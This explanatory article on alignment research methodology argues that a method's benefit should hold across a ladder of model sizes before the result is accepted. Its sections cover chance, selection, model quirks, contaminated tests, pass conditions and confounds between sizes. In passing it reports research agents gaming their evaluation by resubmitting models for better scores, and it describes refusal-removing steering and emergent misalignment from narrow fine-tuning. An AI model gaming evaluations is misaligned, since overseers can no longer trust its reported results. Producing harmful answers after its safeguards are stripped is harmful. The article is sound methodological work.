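# Requiring Consistent Trends Across Model Sizes Before Accepting an Alignment Result

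## Why one model size is not enough

AI alignment researchers can check their results by testing them on models of different sizes. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as people want and avoid harm, such as giving a model special instructions, training it further on examples of good behaviour, or rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, so a 7B model has seven billion and a 13M model has thirteen million. A method that makes a 2B model more honest may not do the same for a model a hundred times larger, and the larger model usually matters more because it is more capable and more people rely on it.

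Researchers nevertheless have good reason to start with small models, which take less time and compute to train. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief). The target models had 2B to 7B parameters, and each attempt needed about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, so an agent could try hundreds of ideas. The team then applied the best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, similarly advises human researchers to keep routine experiments under about 16 hours and to think hard about using a smaller model if theirs is slow.

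Testing a method at only one model size risks a spurious result, in which the measured benefit comes from chance, selection, a quirk of one model or a flaw in the measurement rather than from the method working as claimed.

### Four sources of spurious results

A training run's seed determines its random choices, such as the order in which the examples appear. Researchers can repeat a run with other seeds to see how much the result varies by chance, which can be a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on harmless instructions five times, changing only the seed, and gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though some of the gap came from randomness in how the models generate answers.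 If the first run had included an ineffective safety method and the second had been its baseline, the method would have seemed to cut harmful answers by nine percentage points. Fraser and colleagues add that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the computing required.

Results from larger models also vary by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a spread of 7.7 points between seeds for one 35B model, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. Evaluation adds noise too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated the evaluation of nine unchanged models with 20 seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on mathematics tests. One of those tests has only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer adds about three points. Some effects are still clear despite this noise. In the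 experiments of Fraser and colleagues, further training made the models more harmful in every case, and only the size of the increase was unstable.

Random noise has a larger effect on results when researchers report the best of many methods. Suppose a researcher tries 150 methods that all do nothing, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 150 will show a gain of about 8 points on average, even if nobody cheats. Perez tells researchers to try many things, since the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works. That is sensible, but it means that a published success is often the result of a long search. Chen and colleagues warn that their own headline scores are too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy evaluations. Some of their agents exploited this effect: the team confirmed 39 cases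 of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score. The winning methods also beat the untrained models in almost all of a set of open-ended audits that weren't used for selection, so the gains here were probably real but overstated.

A result can be repeatable but hold for only one kind of model. DoLa is a technique for making a language model's answers more truthful without further training. The model computes each next word through a stack of layers, and DoLa favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Its inventors published results only for the Llama 1 family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers. One TruthfulQA score measures the weight a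 model gives to the true answers. With DoLa, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.52 for Llama 1 7B, stayed at 0.49 for Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Qwen 2 7B. Outside Llama 1, only Pythia gained much. The paper's proposed explanation is that DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually from layer to layer, whereas in the models inspected, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with earlier ones provides little information.

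The test itself can also be flawed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, and several groups had found that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a popular benchmark, MATH-500, but found little or none for a Llama model of similar size. Given only the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model wrote out the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The problems had evidently leaked into Qwen's training data. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards still helped, but random ones gave no reliable gain.

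Leaked problems may be only part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training on incorrect rewards also raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, a newer model with weaker signs of memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same answers and the same random rewards, and the gains differed, so some property of the starting model also matters. Either way, a researcher who tried a new training signal only on Qwen2.5 and tested it only on MATH-500 could have credited the signal with an improvement that random rewards also produce.

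### The rule and its terms

Under this safeguard, researchers accept an alignment method only if its measured benefit holds or grows across a series of increasingly large models.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes built with the same architecture and similar data and training. A size ladder is the ordered set of model sizes on which researchers test the method, say 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. The benefit is the difference between the outcome with the method and the outcome with the baseline at the same model size. In symbols, for a model with $N$ parameters,

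$$B(N) = M_{\text{method}}(N) - M_{\text{baseline}}(N),$$

where $M$ is the chosen measure, with its sign set so that higher is better. The baseline is often the same model without the method.

A method's effect has to be measured against the same model without it, because larger models do better at most tasks anyway. On Qwen 2, for example, the TruthfulQA score without DoLa rises from 0.58 at 7B to 0.63 at 72B, while the score with DoLa falls from 0.51 to 0.46. DoLa's effect therefore goes from −0.07 to −0.17, so it is mildly harmful on the small model and more than twice as harmful on the large one.

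The rule gives uneven protection against the four kinds of error. It protects best against chance, because each size needs its own runs and the method would have to be lucky at every size. It also guards against selection, provided the other sizes played no part in choosing the method. If a researcher compares 150 methods on every size and reports the one with the best-looking curve, the selection problem remains. The rule's protection against a quirk depends on how many models share the quirk. Testing several sizes exposes a peculiarity of one checkpoint, but DoLa could have passed a test that used only Llama 1 models. The rule is weakest against a faulty test, because models of one family learn from similar data and the same leaked problems can spoil the measurement however many sizes are tested. This is why Wu and colleagues recommend clean benchmarks and, where feasible, several model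 series.

### Filtering and forecasting

Researchers can use the rule for two purposes that are easily confused. They can filter out false results within the range of sizes tested, rejecting a method that helps at 1B but does nothing at 3B or 8B. They can also forecast, using the trend to predict that the benefit will persist in a model larger than any tested.

Using a trend across model sizes to filter results is easier than using it to forecast. Filtering concerns only sizes that researchers have already measured, so more runs or a better test can reduce the remaining doubt. A forecast also requires assuming that whatever produces the trend continues past the last measurement, which no number of runs inside the tested range can establish. Yet alignment researchers often want the forecast most, because the model they worry about may not exist yet.

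Forecasting from small models is established practice elsewhere in machine learning, and experience there gives some idea of how difficult it is. Scaling laws are fitted curves that predict the loss of a large language model (its error in predicting text) from smaller models or smaller training sets. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected results for 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 such curves, and noted that there had been little work on how best to estimate and interpret them. Loss should be easier to extrapolate than the benefit of an alignment method, which is a difference between two noisy scores, often on a small benchmark. More encouragingly, *Small-to-Large Generalization* found that when the training data changes, the predictions of small and large models generally shift in a highly correlated way. The match is not exact,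 and the finding concerns choices of data, not alignment methods.

### How alignment researchers came to plot against size

In an early, thorough example from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used seven models of different sizes to compare several simple ways of making a model helpful, honest and harmless. The models ranged from 13M to 52B parameters, most about four times the size of the one before. All seven had the same ratio of width to depth and were trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of text.

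The simplest method was a prompt, 4,600 words of text placed before the user's question. It consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On the team's own tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the gain from the prompt increased with model size. The team also looked for an "alignment tax", a loss of capability that comes with better behaviour. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the 13B and 52B models did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, with no clear dependence on size. A team with only a small model would have concluded that prompting damages programming ability, which was true of that model but not of the 13B and 52B models.

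Other techniques in the study followed a similar pattern. Askell and colleagues trained preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them, on public material such as Stack Exchange posts before training them on a small set of human comparisons. With 500 comparisons, the public-data stage helped models above about 1B parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. When the opening text was toxic, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models, which led the team to suggest that such methods may be hard to evaluate on small ones. A strict filter applied across every model size would have rejected these techniques, even though they worked at the sizes people cared about.

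Their stated reasons for plotting results against size were to learn how each technique scales and how it compares with the alternatives, not to weed out false results. For preference models, they also wanted to set expectations for reinforcement learning, since a model that has great difficulty recognising a good outcome will probably also have difficulty learning to produce one. In the terms above, this is mostly forecasting. Using a size ladder as a condition for believing a result is a later interpretation of the practice and does not come from the 2021 paper.

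The same paper describes two measurement problems that testing more sizes did not remove. In the toxicity test, prompted models tended to go on to write the human's reply, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!". These pleasantries lowered the toxicity score more than the techniques under study did, and the team had to block them. In a separate comparison, contractors chose between answers from different models. Their ratings climbed steadily from 197M to 13B parameters but barely changed between 13B and 52B, which on its own would suggest that scale had stopped helping. The team did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the plateau to the contractors' training and incentives.

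Later alignment studies continued to vary model size, in different ways. One red-teaming study, in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour, used three sizes, which is too few for a clear trend according to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The 2023 weak-to-strong paper varied the sizes of two models at once.

Perez recommends that alignment researchers plot quantities such as parameter count on logarithmic axes and look for clean trends, with at least 300 test examples per measurement, so that they can spot predictable patterns quickly. He does not require testing at several model sizes before accepting a method.

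*Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay on choosing safety research projects, proposes that good ideas work at all model sizes. A method should therefore succeed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which hundreds of tiny models can train in seconds, and it must also succeed at large scale before anyone calls it general. The essay then says this premise is false, because some properties that matter for safety, such as the ability to do AI research, appear only in large systems. It therefore treats the premise as a working habit rather than a law. One reader objected in the comments that MNIST is too easy to be a useful first test, because many good ideas need some minimum scale to work and many others work only on very easy data. The objection also applies to a series of model sizes whose smallest model is too weak for the task, because a method can fail on that model for reasons unrelated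 to its merit.

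## Deciding in advance what counts as a consistent benefit

A rule that the benefit must hold or grow with model size is still ambiguous. Suppose a method reduces harmful answers by 6 points at 1B, 9 at 3B, 5 at 8B and 7 at 70B. The benefit is positive at every size but doesn't grow steadily, and whether it holds depends on how much of the variation is noise. A pass condition is a rule, fixed before the runs, for deciding which patterns of benefits are acceptable. Researchers who choose the rule after seeing the results can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding one that the results satisfy.

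### Four pass conditions

The simplest condition is that the benefit is positive at every size on the ladder, or $B(N) > 0$. This wrongly rejects methods that fail only on weak models. For example, it would reject the prompt that Askell and colleagues tested, because the prompt lowered Python scores on their smaller models.

A method can meet the same condition even if its benefit shrinks as models grow. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested ways to stop small AI agents from repeating a tool call that has just failed. The gain shrank steadily with size in every model family, but the largest model had only 1.7B parameters and the gain hadn't reached zero. The researchers declined to predict whether it would reach zero in larger models, or at what size.

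Even a benefit of 0.1 points is positive, so the condition needs a minimum. One option is to measure how much two identical set-ups differ by chance and ignore any smaller benefit, as *Predictable Scaling* (2026) does when it checks how well small experiments rank changes by their full-scale effect. Another is to set the smallest gain worth having. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) estimates the probability that a new feature will reduce the full-scale model's error by more than a stated margin. This second approach makes sense when a tiny gain matters, as it can in a product with billions of users, but it relies on a forecast as well as measurements.

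A more lenient condition requires no significant decline with size. The researcher fits a straight line,

$$B(N) = a + b \log N,$$

and rejects the method only if the slope $b$ is negative by more than chance would explain. The weakness is that noisy experiments pass easily. Take benefits of 12, 9, 6 and 3 points at four evenly spaced sizes (on the logarithmic scale), each with a standard error of 5 points. The slope is −3 points per step, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7.4 to +1.4. The interval includes zero, so a method that may have lost three quarters of its benefit passes. A method that does nothing at any size also passes, because its line is flat. Researchers can repair both faults by requiring a positive benefit as well, and by requiring the whole interval to lie above some tolerable rate of decline. More noise then makes the test harder to pass.

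Requiring a benefit to grow with model size is stricter than the claims made for most methods. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 14B parameters, on about 20,000 maths solutions with long chains of reasoning. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by 11.7, 29.3, 14.3 and 12.6 points from the smallest model to the largest. The training helped at every size, but it fails the growth requirement because the gains shrank after the second-smallest model. A method can also meet the requirement while doing harm, for example if it lowers scores by 9 points on a small model and 1 point on a large one.

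Extrapolating a benefit's growth far beyond the tested model sizes is also unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent scaling-law fits, each based on 128 runs at 4M to 34M parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but varied widely far beyond it, because extrapolation magnified small sampling errors. These were fits of loss, which should be easier to extrapolate than a benefit.

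The last option is to require a positive benefit only at the largest sizes. This accepts methods that fail on weak models, including an added training term in the 2023 weak-to-strong paper that helps only the larger models. Its worse mistakes are false acceptances. When only one or two sizes count, a lucky run or a quirk of one large checkpoint can produce a positive result, which is the problem that testing across sizes was meant to solve. It can also still reject useful methods, such as one intended for small, cheap agents or one tested on questions that the largest models already answer almost perfectly.

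Requiring a positive benefit at every model size is the best starting point for filtering out false results, provided the researcher can deal with models too weak to use the method. For forecasting, the requirement should also limit how much the benefit can decline as models get larger.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

The unit of measurement can decide the verdict. Suppose a method cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20% in a small model and from 10% to 5% in a large one. If $p_0$ is the failure rate of the baseline and $p_1$ the failure rate with the method, a researcher could define the benefit as

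$$p_0 - p_1, \qquad 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

These are the reduction in percentage points, the relative reduction, and the change in log-odds, where the odds are failures divided by successes.

| Unit | Small model (40% to 20%) | Large model (10% to 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 5 |
| Relative reduction in failures | 50% | 50% |
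| Relative increase in successes | 33% | 6% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Measured in percentage points, the method's benefit shrinks by three quarters as model size increases, so it fails any condition that forbids a steep decline. It passes if the benefit is measured as the relative reduction in failures, which is constant. The relative increase in successes, however, falls sharply, even though it is calculated from the same answers.

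Much of the decline in points comes from a ceiling. The large model fails only 10% of the time to begin with, so even a perfect method could gain no more than 10 points. Floors cause a similar problem for scores near zero. Ren and colleagues also trained a 1.5B model from the older Qwen2.5 family, which solved 0.4% of the problems in a programming test before training and 2.7% afterwards. The score rose almost sevenfold, but the gain was only 2.3 points, which they describe as near-floor. A floor can also hide harm, because a score that is already close to zero cannot fall much further.

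In some studies, a raw effect shrinks with model size while a rate persists. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested whether language models can learn the direction of cause and effect from interventional data. Between 25M and 1B parameters, the average measured effect fell 4.4-fold in the control condition and 2.3-fold in the mixed-context condition. At 1B, however, models in the mixed-context condition still got the direction backwards in 14 of 44 test worlds, compared with 3 of 50 in the control. The study treats only scale-independent measures, such as these rates, as comparable between the two sizes.

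The choice between percentage points and relative reduction should depend on the claim. Percentage points suit a claim about how much harm a method prevents in use, because a 20-point drop means 200 fewer failures per thousand requests and a 5-point drop means 50. Relative reduction suits a claim that the method catches a fixed share of failures, which is often what people mean when they say a safeguard still works on a better model. However, relative reduction is unstable when failures are rare. With 300 test questions, a fall from 10% to 5% is only a change from 30 failures to 15, so a few questions either way change the ratio noticeably.

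Log-odds are useful when baseline scores differ widely across model sizes, since they stretch the scale near 0% and 100% and give the same answer, with the sign reversed, for successes and failures. They are harder to explain, and they become infinite if a model never fails or always does, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts. Like other units, they also affect whether a benefit looks consistent. A method that halves failures at every size shows a declining benefit in log-odds, as in the table. Publishing the underlying rates lets readers recompute the benefit in any unit.

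### Do some sound methods need a capable model?

The main objection to requiring a benefit at every size is that some methods depend on abilities that small models lack. A model that can't follow a long instruction won't gain from one, but that is weak evidence about whether the instruction would help a better model. Two studies from 2026 look like examples, although only one supports the objection well.

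In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off the features most closely aligned with refusing harmful requests and compared this with dense steering, which shifts the activity along a single direction associated with refusal. They were testing precision, so success meant more coherent harmful answers for the same amount of internal disturbance, with little damage to other abilities.

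The feature steering recipe failed on Gemma 2 2B. Compared with dense steering at equal disturbance, it lowered scores by 12 to 19 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 44 to 50 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the 9B model, its rate of harmful answers was 7 to 10 points higher than dense steering's, with no clear loss of ability except at the strongest setting. The advantage was much larger at 27B, where feature steering produced coherent harmful answers to 75% of requests. The gentlest dense setting reached 43% and disturbed the model more than twice as much.

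On this evidence, the method seems sound and the 2B model too small for it. Luo and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be separable from reasoning only in larger models. But their baseline applied dense steering across all layers, which spreads the disturbance thinly, while feature steering concentrates it in one layer. When they applied dense steering to the same single layer of the 9B model, it beat feature steering by 3, 6 and 29 points at the three levels of disturbance. They didn't run this stronger baseline at 27B, so the growth in feature steering's advantage from 9B to 27B was measured only against the weaker baseline. The 27B model was also a compressed 4-bit version that solved only 12% of the GSM8K problems without any steering, too few to usefully check whether steering reduced its ability.

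The 2B result also shows that whether a method meets a pass condition can depend on the judge. Under Llama Guard, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, feature steering beat all-layer dense steering even at 2B, so it would have passed a test for a positive benefit at every size. The 2B ranking reversed under a second judge, which checked whether the answer actually carried out the harmful request. At the strongest setting compared, feature steering's success rate was about 5 points higher than dense steering's under Llama Guard (47.7% against 42.3%) but more than 35 points lower under the second judge (0.8% against 36.3%).

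The Qwen3 study supports the objection better. All four models had the same training data and schedule. The table below shows their results on MATH-500, a test close to the training material. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Before training | After training | Points | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9% | 56.2% | −2.7 | −7% | −0.11 |
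| 4B | 70.8% | 86.2% | +15.4 | 53% | +0.95 |
| 8B | 76.8% | 90.1% | +13.3 | 57% | +1.01 |
| 14B | 77.8% | 95.1% | +17.3 | 78% | +1.71 |

This training fails a condition that requires a benefit at every size, because the smallest model did not benefit. If the condition is that the benefit must grow with each increase in size, the training fails when the benefit is measured in points, because of the dip at 8B, but passes in either of the other two units. On a harder maths competition test with more room for improvement, the gains were −0.7, 19.7, 35.7 and 51.3 points.

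Some evidence suggests that the small model really did lack something. After training, its answers on MATH-500 averaged 16,800 tokens, compared with 5,300 for the 14B model. In one example it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its length limit. The 14B model was also much better than the 1.7B model at predicting words that mark a change of approach, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models may copy the length of the reasoning without learning when to check or reconsider.

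The evidence is incomplete. The team repeated the training with other seeds only at 14B, so the 2.7-point loss at 1.7B comes from a single run, and the small model gained on a few tests, including MMLU-Pro. The method is also meant to improve reasoning, not alignment. After the same training, the 14B model fulfilled 53.7% of a set of harmful requests, up from 20.0%. A pass condition based only on reasoning scores would have allowed this increase.

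### Naming the minimum capability before the runs

Researchers can answer the objection and keep the test by stating, before the runs, how capable a model must be for the method to apply, and requiring a benefit at every size above that level. They can check whether a model reaches the level from its baseline score, without knowing whether the method works. Using different questions for this check than for measuring the benefit is safer, because otherwise a lucky baseline score would both qualify a model and make its benefit look smaller.

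Setting the minimum capability level after seeing the results defeats the test, because researchers can then blame any failure in smaller models on insufficient capability. Suppose a useless method is equally likely to score above or below zero at each of four model sizes, independently. It has a one in sixteen chance of scoring above zero at all four. If the researcher can choose any minimum after seeing the results, the method passes whenever the largest model scores above zero, which is half the time.

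The Qwen3 results also show that a threshold chosen after seeing the results can easily be wrong. Two models from other families improved despite starting below 65% on MATH-500, roughly the score that the four models above might suggest the training requires. InternLM2.5-20B went from 53.7% to 80.3% on the same training data, and Gemma 3 27B went from 26.3% to 89.1%. Gemma reached 65.3% after just 20 training steps, so its low starting score may have reflected trouble with presenting answers more than with mathematics.

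A minimum of 4B parameters would fit those results better, but it fits less well with results from other training data. When the team trained models on solutions to an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, Qwen3 8B gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 and the much larger InternLM model gained 0.8. They conclude that parameter count alone doesn't reliably indicate capability. The failure at 1.7B is therefore a good reason to include a minimum in the next experiment and test it on new models, but a minimum chosen because of that failure can't be used to count the original experiment as a success.

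The condition should also specify when to measure. Halfway through its first pass over the training data, the 14B model scored 39.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, down from 41.8% at the start. It finished at 63.3%. A researcher free to choose the checkpoint at each size could make the benefit look either consistent or inconsistent.

A complete pass condition for a method that reduces harmful answers could look like this, with figures that are only illustrative:

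> We will test four model sizes and count every model whose baseline scores at least 60% on a separate set of instruction-following questions. On each counted model at the end of training, the method must remove at least 20% of the harmful answers that remain with our best simple prompt, according to both judges. The share removed must not fall by more than 10 percentage points from the smallest counted model to the largest, allowing for the uncertainty in both. General knowledge scores must not drop by more than 2 points. We will publish the results for all four models. If fewer than three reach the 60% minimum, the test is inconclusive.

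## Choosing models so that size is the main difference

A pass condition tests the effect of size only if size is the main difference between the models. Models in a released family usually differ in other ways too. The smallest and largest may have been trained on different amounts of text, distilled from different teacher models, or put through different final stages of training. Researchers also often change their own settings when they move to a larger model. Any of these differences can create a trend in the benefit that size did not cause, or hide a trend that it did cause.

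### What else changes along a ladder

Training data often differs between models in the same family. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its 1B model on 2 trillion tokens and its 27B model on 14 trillion, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter for the small model and 520 for the large one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists audio data for only three of the models, the largest of which has 12B parameters. The simplest remedy is to pick a family with one dataset, such as Qwen3, whose models from 0.6B to 235B all share about 36 trillion tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

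When models of different sizes are trained on the same amount of data, the number of tokens per parameter changes with size. Askell and colleagues gave every model 400 billion tokens, which is about 31,000 per parameter for their smallest model and 8 for their largest. Researchers who train their own models can separate the effect of size from the effect of this ratio by varying both. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* to compare optimisers, the algorithms that decide how to adjust a model's parameters during training. They used four model sizes from 130M to 1.2B parameters and up to eight times the usual ratio of data to parameters. An optimiser called Muon was best at low ratios but not at the highest.

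Small differences in data can also matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, two of the OLMo-2 checkpoints that responded differently to the same random rewards were only 5 billion tokens apart, after 3,896 billion tokens of shared training.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is harder to correct for. The Qwen team used it in post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) for the Qwen3 models up to 14B, with the 32B and 235B models as teachers. A benefit could look steady up to 14B because those models share teachers, then change at 32B because that model was trained differently. Researchers can avoid this by starting from the base models, which have not had post-training, and giving them all the same further training. That doesn't work if the base models were themselves distilled, as they were for Gemma 3 and for the small models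 in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), which learned from an 8B model on data from only the last and most heavily filtered phase of the 8B model's training. In such families, a ladder should include only models distilled in the same way.

Post-training can change a result at a fixed size. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments but did little for the already post-trained version of the same model. A comparison across sizes should therefore use models from the same training stage, with the same prompt format and reasoning settings. Unequal reasoning settings can hide part of the gap between sizes. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a 35B Qwen model led a 9B one on multiple-choice medical questions by 4.3 points when neither could reason before answering, but by 1.4 points when only the smaller model could.

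Fine-tuning adds further differences between model sizes. Many researchers use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small adapter beside them. The adapter's rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a square weight matrix of width $d$, the adapter has $2rd$ parameters and the matrix has $d^2$, so their ratio is $2r/d$. Qwen3's 0.6B and 14B models have widths of 1,024 and 5,120, so a rank of 32 gives the small model an adapter 6.25% as large as the matrix, compared with 1.25% for the large model. Neither a fixed rank nor a fixed ratio is clearly fair, so researchers should try at least two ranks at each size and check that the trend holds across them.

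The largest model in a series tends to be run at lower numerical precision than the others, because it may not fit in memory unless researchers store its parameters with fewer bits. For example, Luo and colleagues steered a 4-bit version of a 27B model. Using one precision throughout is best. If the largest model needs 4 bits, running a smaller one at both 4 bits and the higher precision gives some idea of how much the rounding affects the benefit.

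In reinforcement learning, a penalty often keeps the trained model near its starting point. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D$ is the KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved) and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The same $\beta$ can allow different amounts of movement at different sizes. If the rewards for the starting model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best solution has $D = \sigma^2/2\beta^2$ and raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$. A larger model whose rewards vary twice as much will move four times as far and gain four times as much, which could look like a method that improves with scale. The remedy is to adjust $\beta$ at each size until the divergence matches, as a study of lie-detector oversight did with a fixed divergence target.

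### How unequal tuning creates a false trend

The learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is during training, can't stay the same at every model size. The Qwen team used fitted curves to choose a separate learning rate and batch size for each Qwen3 model. Extrapolating from small models takes less compute but is riskier. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned settings on 124M and 210M models and extended them to 583M and 720M models, with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002. Wen and colleagues searched more widely on their own 520M models and generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better.

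*Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that tuning matters more than any other factor when learning from small models. The team trained language models from scratch with many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4M to 34M parameters and checked the predictions on models up to 268M. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they couldn't fit a usable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. How they counted parameters made little difference.

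Small models need this effort because good settings are rarer for them. At 4M parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. A researcher who tries ten random combinations at each size has a 56% chance of finding a good one at 4M and a 96% chance at 134M, so the small model is more likely to end up poorly tuned.

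This matters for a method's benefit because the method and the baseline each need tuning. Let $g_{\text{method}}(N)$ and $g_{\text{baseline}}(N)$ be the points that each loses through imperfect tuning. The measured benefit is then

$$\hat{B}(N) = B(N) - g_{\text{method}}(N) + g_{\text{baseline}}(N).$$

Errors from poor tuning cancel if both sides of the comparison lose the same amount, but not if the researcher tunes one side and leaves the other on default settings. The table below assumes a true benefit of 4 points at every size and a loss from poor tuning that shrinks as models grow.

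| Model | Points lost through poor tuning | Measured benefit, baseline poorly tuned | Measured benefit, method poorly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Medium | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Large | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A poorly tuned baseline makes a steady benefit appear to shrink as models get larger, and a poorly tuned method makes it appear to grow. If poor tuning lowers the baseline's scores by 6, 3 and 1 points from the smallest model to the largest, a method with no effect would appear to help by those amounts. It would then pass a test that only requires a positive benefit at every size.

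Several papers had claimed that new optimisers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but Wen and colleagues found that much of this speedup came from comparing against a poorly tuned baseline. For a 100M-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe gave up to a twofold speedup. Against a well-tuned baseline, the best new optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100M parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2B, so the benefit still shrank with size after careful tuning.

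Giving each method the same number of trials may not be enough, because some methods are harder to tune. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared two places to put a model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. The older arrangement remained harder to tune even though the team gave it about four times as many trials at 4M and 34M. It is better to keep tuning each method until further trials stop helping. This is practical on small models if researchers scale data with model size, because one 1B run then uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4M.

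These results concern the loss of models trained from scratch on fixed data. They don't show that large models are insensitive to fine-tuning settings, especially when the outcome being measured is alignment.

### When the optimiser matters more than size

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning, for example when a model trained to write insecure code also produces text expressing a wish to harm people. In 2026, two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models are more prone to it.

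A researcher posting on the forum LessWrong as Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, tested 12 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models from 270M to 235B parameters. Above 1B, they all misbehaved at roughly the same rate, with no systematic effect of size or family. The team then trained four sizes of Qwen3 with four optimisers, four datasets and two batch sizes. The choice of optimiser produced a sevenfold spread in the rate of misbehaviour, with Muon lowest and Lion highest. The optimisers still differed among models with the same training loss, so the harmful ones weren't simply learning the task better.

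Part of the explanation may be how the optimisers distributed their changes. Lion and Adam concentrated the adapter's changes in a few directions, whereas Muon spread them almost evenly. Penalising concentrated changes made models trained with Lion and Adam less misaligned, although Lion's were still much more misaligned than Muon's. SGD, a simpler optimiser, didn't fit the pattern. The team mostly used default optimiser settings, so some of the sevenfold difference could come from unequal tuning.

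Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that susceptibility to misalignment increased with size. They trained one copy of each of 13 models, from 4B to 671B parameters, on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two copies' alignment scores. The correlation between model size and the difference in scores was 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200B. In a similar experiment with reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90.

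Other differences between the models make these correlations hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version both have 671B parameters, but their gaps on a ten-point scale were 3.74 and 1.82, so something other than size had a large effect. The largest open models in the study were also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein plotted total parameters, 671B for DeepSeek and 235B for the largest Qwen. Those models use about 37B and 22B parameters per token, so a plot of active parameters would put both below the 70B Llama model instead of above it.

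Training length may also have contributed. Every model trained for about 40 steps, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8, before the misalignment appeared. If smaller models learn more slowly, a fixed number of steps overtrains the largest models most. Stopping each model at the same level of task performance would test this. The learning rate also mattered for GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein list at 200B parameters based on an outside estimate. Cutting the rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

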